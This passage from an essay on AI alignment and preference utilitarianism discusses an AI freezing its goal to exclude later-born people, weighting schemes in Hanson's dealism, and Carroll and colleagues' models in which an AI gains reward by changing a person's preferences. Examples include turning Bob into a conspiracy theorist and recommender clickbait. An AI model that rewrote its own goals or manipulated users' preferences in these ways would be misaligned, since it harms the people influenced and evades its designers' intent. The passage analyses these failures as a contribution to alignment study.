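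Another commenter, jimmy, wanted the AI to maximise jimmy's own utility, counting other people only as far as jimmy cared about them. Giving them any more weight was cooperation, which jimmy welcomed because it made the project more likely to succeed. On this view, the right people to include were those the designers could easily trade with, and living people are the easiest.

In the example, this defence works if Ann and Ben each value Cara's share at half of what it is worth to her. B then gives each of them 3 + 4 = 7, so at T0 it scores 14 against 12 for A. After Cara's birth B scores 22, because her own 8 now counts too. The AI prefers B at both dates, so the conflict disappears and freezing the list at T0 does Cara no harm.

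But this depends on how much Ann and Ben happen to care. If they value Cara's share at a fraction k, B scores 6 + 16k at T0, which exceeds 12 only if k is more than 3/8. At k = 0.3, B scores 10.8, so the AI freezes its goal and Cara gets nothing. Wedrifid partly admits this, writing "Lucky them" of the future people whom the living care about.

What Ann and Ben want for Cara also matters. They may want her to get whatever *she* wants, as the calculation assumes, or they may want her to keep up their religion and farm their land. In the second case, the frozen goal could serve her badly even if they care about her enormously.

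The defence may also justify counting only the AI's builders. Robin Hanson asked in the thread why the AI should consider anyone else, since the builders may care about other people anyway. If Ann's and Ben's concern is enough to protect Cara, the builders' concern should be enough to protect Ann and Ben. Jimmy's reason for counting other living people is that the builders need their cooperation, but this doesn't apply to Cara, who has nothing to offer at T0.

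LauraABJ worried that an AI serving the preferences of unaltered humans alive today would leave them no room to grow and change afterwards. But LauraABJ also feared that a goal that follows people's changing preferences would eventually lead to wireheading, in which people settle for direct stimulation of pleasure, and saw no easy way to avoid both. Kutta's point about future selves is a partial reply. If Ann wants the AI to respect whatever she comes to want after careful thought, U″ will respect it. But U″ allows only the growth that people at T0 approve of in advance. A goal frozen in 1700 would have excluded many of the moral changes we are now glad of, because people then would not have welcomed them.

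### Presentism and its rivals

In population ethics, presentism is the view that only present people count. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* discusses it alongside other theories on which the importance of someone's welfare depends on when, or whether, that person exists. Each theory treats some people as "extra". For presentism these are future people, for actualism people who never actually exist, and for necessitarianism people whose existence depends on our choice. These theories are attractive because they typically don't require us to create happy people for their own sake, and U′ is attractive for the same reason.

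Cara is a problem for presentism in particular, because she will be born whichever plan the AI chooses. Under actualism and necessitarianism, she counts at T0, and B wins by 14 to 12 at both dates. A utilitarian can therefore leave out people who might never exist without leaving out Cara.

Presentism can lead the AI to give Cara an awful life, not just deny her a share of some land. Thornley notes that many philosophers reject versions of presentism that don't count extra people even when their lives are awful, because these versions make it wrong to accept a small loss to prevent a huge number of such lives. U′ is one of these versions. If plan A gave Cara −20 instead of 0, the AI at T0 would still score it at 12, and after the rewrite it would carry it out.

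Actualism also has trouble over time when the choice determines who exists. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) describes a two-step choice. You can create Alice alone, with a well-being of 3, or go on to a second choice in which both Alice and Bob will exist. There you can give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. At the second step both people count, so a utilitarian picks 2 and 5. Foreseeing this, an actualist stops at the first step, where Alice gets 3. Alice is then the only person who ever exists, and so the only one who counts, but she could have had 4 at the second step.

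Gustafsson stipulates that you can't control the second choice when you make the first. A machine that can edit its own goal doesn't have this limitation. If Alice were already alive and the machine were running U′, it could change its goal to count only her from then on, create Bob, and give them 4 and 1. This would avoid the loss to Alice, but Bob would get 1 instead of 5.

*Repugnance and replacement* describes the same reversal in a choice between populations. One option is best for present people but unfair to the additional people it creates. Once those people exist, another option looks better, and the chooser would switch to it if they still could. The essay suggests anticipating this and not creating the additional people.

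In a conference talk, Nakamura (2026) used consistency over time to explain why creating a miserable life seems wrong while declining to create a happy one seems permissible. Creating the miserable life conflicts with the later viewpoint, when someone exists whose life is going badly, whereas declining to create the happy life leaves nobody with a complaint. On this approach, the earlier decision must be acceptable from the later viewpoint. U″ achieves consistency the opposite way, by making the AI at T1 decide from the viewpoint of T0.

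### Freezing values or rewinding them

Wei Dai's 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, has an entry on utilitarianism and links back to the 2010 post. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Wei Dai, 2011) discusses an agent that starts out caring about everyone but, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. It therefore cares about fewer people over time, whereas U′ covers more.

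An example in the comments shows how a selfish agent can come into conflict with its later self. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units, but the chooser will take the 1 unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

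Wei Dai expected an AI whose concern had shrunk in this way to switch to a fixed copy of its current values, just as the AI with U′ fixes its list. An AI would use its way of making decisions to judge that way of making decisions. Humans seem to judge theirs by something else, which Wei Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", so a human might conclude that the change in values had been a mistake and that the values should be rewound to what they were before. Wei Dai did not decide between freezing and rewinding.

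Rewinding all the way leads the selfish agent back to caring about everyone. This doesn't work for U′, because at each earlier date it includes only the people alive then, and before the first person existed it includes no one.

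## Other ways to choose whose preferences count, and when

Robin Hanson's approach, which Wei Dai suggested at the end of the post, counts past, future and merely possible people. This set of people never changes, so births and deaths would give an AI using the approach no reason to freeze its goal. The approach still needs a way to set how much weight each person gets.

### Hanson's deals

Hanson calls the approach dealism, and *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* presents it as a way of looking at policy discussions. People in an organisation want different things, and being moral is only one of them. They can still share advisers who help them find the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Moving to the frontier can benefit everyone, but people have to negotiate which point on it to choose.

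In a comment on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Hanson called dealism "my version of utilitarianism" and asked how many creatures the AI's implicit deal should cover. At one extreme, a dictator enforces the preferences of the moment. At the other, the AI weighs the preferences of every creature that ever existed or could exist. Hanson warned that anything short of the second extreme may be a slippery slope to ignoring possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then perhaps people with low IQs; U′ already ignores the first two groups.

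Unlike preference utilitarianism, dealism as Hanson describes it in the essay is not a theory of what is morally right. Caplan (2012) doubted that the view was as practical as Hanson made it sound. If you bump into an angry drunk in a bar, for instance, apologising will probably work better than offering money. Caplan suspected that Hanson's real reason for favouring deals was moral, a belief that it is right to keep agreements and wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal. The difference matters for an AI's builders because, if they favour deals only for the benefits they get, they have no reason to include anyone who can't offer them something in return.

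### Why equal weights decide nothing

Wei Dai had asked about giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function. A commenter, RobinZ, pointed out that this would not favor any plan over another. Suppose one possible creature scores plan A at 6 out of 10 and plan B at 3, while another with the opposite tastes scores A at 4 and B at 7. Each plan then totals 10. Every possible creature has a counterpart like this, so all plans tie.

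Wei Dai agreed and explained that the question was rhetorical, meant to show that Hanson's solution was incomplete. Hanson replied that the result makes the rule impotent, not wrong. To break the tie, the AI would create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences.

This tie-break would stop the AI from filling the world with new, easily pleased people, unless existing people wanted them. But it gives a special role to whoever exists when the AI applies it, and that group changes. If Cara's preferences count fully once she is born, the AI at T0 still prefers plan A and still foresees that its later self will choose B. Hanson's tie-break needs a further rule about time to avoid the problem with U′.

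### What the weights should depend on

Unequal weights avoid the tie, so most of the argument in the thread was about how to set them. Wei Dai thought the word "deal" suggested cooperation more than altruism, and asked why a deal would give any weight to animals, which have little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that creatures with little to offer may get little. Mattnewport replied that chickens have nothing to offer except their flesh and can't threaten anyone, and gave this as the reason for ignoring their preferences. Mattnewport considered this position reasonable but nothing like utilitarianism.

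Hanson said that the best deals look a lot like maximising a weighted average of everyone's utilities. Wei Dai disagreed, citing a counterexample. To see how the two can differ in a simple case, suppose Ann and Ben can choose utilities of 10 for Ann and 0 for Ben, the reverse, or 4 each. The compromise is on the Pareto frontier, and they might well agree to it. But no weighted average selects it, because one of them must have at least half the weight, and giving that person 10 yields an average of at least 5, while the compromise yields 4. If they were willing to toss a coin for the 10, each could expect 5, so the compromise would no longer be on the Pareto frontier.

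The weights were the main issue for mattnewport. If they reflect what people can offer and credibly threaten, the result is closer to "might is right" than to utilitarianism. Hanson added that creatures also get weight because others who have something to offer care about them.

Another commenter, denisbider, argued that bargaining power stops mattering once a superintelligent AI controls everything, because nobody can offer it anything or threaten it. So, in denisbider's view, every past, present and potential creature should count equally. Wei Dai replied that the AI's values would come from its programmers. If Hanson were the programmer, people's weights would depend on how much they had helped to create the AI, or on how much the helpers cared about them. Denisbider thought this was plain selfishness. Vladimir Nesov disagreed, arguing that someone can care a great deal about people who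 never help and still have game-theoretic reasons to do more for those who do.

Mattnewport has the better case that dealism isn't utilitarianism. Utilitarians normally give equally strong preferences equal weight whoever holds them, and Hanson's essay distinguishes dealism from their view. Dealism also does less for future people than the slippery-slope warning suggests. Give Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each and Cara a weight of w. Plan A scores 12 and plan B scores 6 + 8w, so B wins only if w is more than 3/4. Cara has nothing to offer at T0, so all her weight must come from Ann's and Ben's concern for her. If they contribute equally, each must value her share at more than 3/8 of what it is worth to her, the same threshold as under U″. If the parties renegotiate once Cara can bargain for herself, her weight rises and the AI's goal changes again.

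### One person with two possible selves

Even if the AI knows whose preferences count, it still has to decide which version of each person to consult. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, they will come to prefer it to the other.

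Suppose that in Oxford you would score your own life 0, which is neutral, and life as a fiddler in Sweden −2. In Sweden you would score the fiddler's life 8 and the Oxford life 6. Bykvist lets each possible self judge only the life it leads, so the comparison is between the 0 from Oxford and the 8 from Sweden, and Sweden is better for you.

Your *actual* preferences can't guide your choice, because they depend on it. Whether you went to Oxford or Sweden, the place you went to would be best. Adding up the attitudes of all your possible selves fails too, because for every possible self who favours a life, another dislikes it equally strongly. RobinZ's cancellation argument therefore also applies within a single person. Counting only the selves you could actually become avoids the tie, but Bykvist sees no reason why a self who would hate the fiddler's life should count against it if you would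 love that life when you led it.

This is a sensible way to choose a career, but it would also justify Persuade. The persuaded Ann rates her life 10, while the Ann whom the AI serves rates hers 6. Bykvist counts only things a person positively favours, which does rule out some manufactured satisfaction. Wanting not to have a headache usually means disliking headaches and feeling neutral about their absence, so creating and satisfying that want does you no good. But a capable persuader could still create positive enthusiasm. Bykvist explicitly leaves the creation of new preferences, and conflicts between preferences at different times, to another theory.

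### Wishes a person has given up

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether an old wish about the present should count as much as a conflicting current wish of the same strength, and if so, whether always or only sometimes.

The view that past preferences never count is hard to defend. People can still fulfil an old wish about the present, as they do when they keep a deathbed promise. Valuing only the pleasure of getting what one wants would rule out old wishes, but it would also rule out many current ones, such as a parent's wish for a daughter to be happy whether or not the parent ever hears about it.

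Counting preferences no matter when they are held has odd results. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling, but now has a weaker wish to sell. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house, against his sister's current wishes. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between a world of living beings who have the experiences they want and a world where everyone has died but the things they wanted exist. If the dead had strong enough wishes, the second world would be the better choice under this rule.

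The remaining option is to count past wishes only sometimes. Parfit noted that some wishes are conditional, as when someone wants a thing tomorrow only if they still want it then. The AI can drop those when the person changes their mind. But other wishes are unconditional, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no principled reason to give them less weight. One could count past wishes only when they don't conflict with present ones, but then the value of satisfying a wish would depend on what else people happen to want. Rønnow-Rasmussen holds that intrinsic value can't depend on outside circumstances in this way, and concludes that preference utilitarians have a serious problem.

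U″ is more extreme than "always". If Tom's sister opposed the sale at T0 but has since changed her mind, U″ still counts her opposition in full and ignores her new wish. Once everyone alive at T0 has died, U″ counts only the preferences of dead people.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what an AI would do under different answers to this question. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent acts in steps. Each action a moves the world from a state s to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward.

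The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything about the person that affects their evaluations. An action can change θ as well as the state s. Each version of the person can rate every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state, so a designer has to decide which versions' ratings the AI adds up. Because θ can include beliefs and moods, a change in θ isn't always a change in preferences.

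In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings for each step are:

| Who is rating | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

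Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he holds them at each step. The first exposure is rated -100 and every later one is rated 100. Over two steps, exposing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This is an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy makes the person want something different from what they would want if the AI did nothing.

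Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the world is deterministic and the AI can't reverse the change. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by some positive margin, then adding up current ratings creates an influence incentive over any sufficiently long period. The cost of changing the person is finite, whereas the gain keeps accumulating. (Bob's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar.)

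Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a better immediate rating even though it leaves the user disillusioned. A longer horizon removes that incentive but may make slower forms of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction.

One could object that the AI is right to change Bob if he really will be so pleased. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the ratings of Bob's two selves are comparable. If natural Bob could raise his objection enough to outweigh all the later gains, the changed Bob could raise his ratings too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

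They also apply exactly the same numbers to a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but will want it once energised. Someone who would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't get both results from a general rule based only on the ratings.

Using the person's *initial* ratings protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and pulls him back if he drifts away. The case of Derek, adapted from Parfit, shows another failure. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. The AI can motivate him to start. He will then dislike the life, rating it −10 a step, and the AI will keep encouraging him because the original Derek wanted it to.

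### Eight goals for the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals, including these two:

| Goal | Whose ratings count | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Locks in old wishes and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
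| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they evolve | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's current ones, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait and can't plan |
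| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must know which set that is, and it can still lead to influence, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires every version of the person to rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which no other passing policy is rated higher by some version and lower by none.

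This rule allows some influence. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, although Charlie ends up anxious and also dissatisfied, since he now wants three. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

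They conclude that all eight goals either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and assume the AI knows how each version of the person would rate everything, so the results show the failures are possible but not how common they are. They also don't rule out a ninth goal that does better. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

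Existing systems already involve such a choice. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to real-time reward, while standard training on human feedback is closest to final reward because people rate a response after reading it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a rater's preferences can shift even while they label a series of examples, though training assumes the labels are independent.

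### How the model compares with Wei Dai's formulas

Real-time reward corresponds to the half of U that rewards persuasion, with Bob in Ann's place. If U uses the preferences people have at the end, final reward matches that half even more closely.

Initial reward corresponds to U″ with one person on the list. Derek's case shows that judging outcomes by someone's initial preferences doesn't stop the AI from changing that person's preferences. The AI gets no reward for making Derek easier to satisfy, but it may still change him while pursuing something he wanted at T0.

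Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that plans afresh at each step using the person's current ratings, which is close to U′ for one person. It encourages the ambitious Derek and stops doing so once he is unhappy. But updating the ratings doesn't help Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, because he will keep asking for more of the same. Stuart Armstrong's proposal to consult current preferences has the same weakness, in addition to the danger that the AI will rewrite its goal.

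The model follows one person throughout, so it has no births or deaths, and therefore no equivalent of Replace or of Cara joining the list. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to a society by letting the reward function represent everyone's combined preferences. Cara's birth would then change the reward function from the total for Ann and Ben to the total for all three.

ParetoUD might not settle the land dispute even then. Suppose doing nothing with the land gives each person 2, for a total of 4 without Cara and 6 with her. Plan A totals 12 whether or not she is counted, and plan B totals 6 without her and 14 with her. Both plans beat doing nothing on both totals, but A is better without Cara and B is better with her, so the rule allows either plan and gives the AI no way to choose between them. This differs from Bob's case, where the rule permits too little.

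### Judging how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the same kind of model but focus on how preferences develop rather than which ones to satisfy. They describe layers of preferences, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, and treat alignment as the problem of controlling an AI's influence on all of these over time. In their view, changes to preferences should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection.

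They also point out that asking people what they want partly creates the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The 2010 thread didn't consider this problem for U″. If the AI has to ask people what they want at T0, it can influence the preferences it is about to freeze by how it words the question.

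Judging how a preference changed could distinguish Persuade from a change of mind that Ann reaches on her own, which none of Wei Dai's three sums does by itself. But timing would still matter, because Ann would reject the result of Persuade if asked beforehand and endorse it if asked afterwards. A requirement of reflective endorsement therefore still has to specify whether she reflects before or after Persuade.
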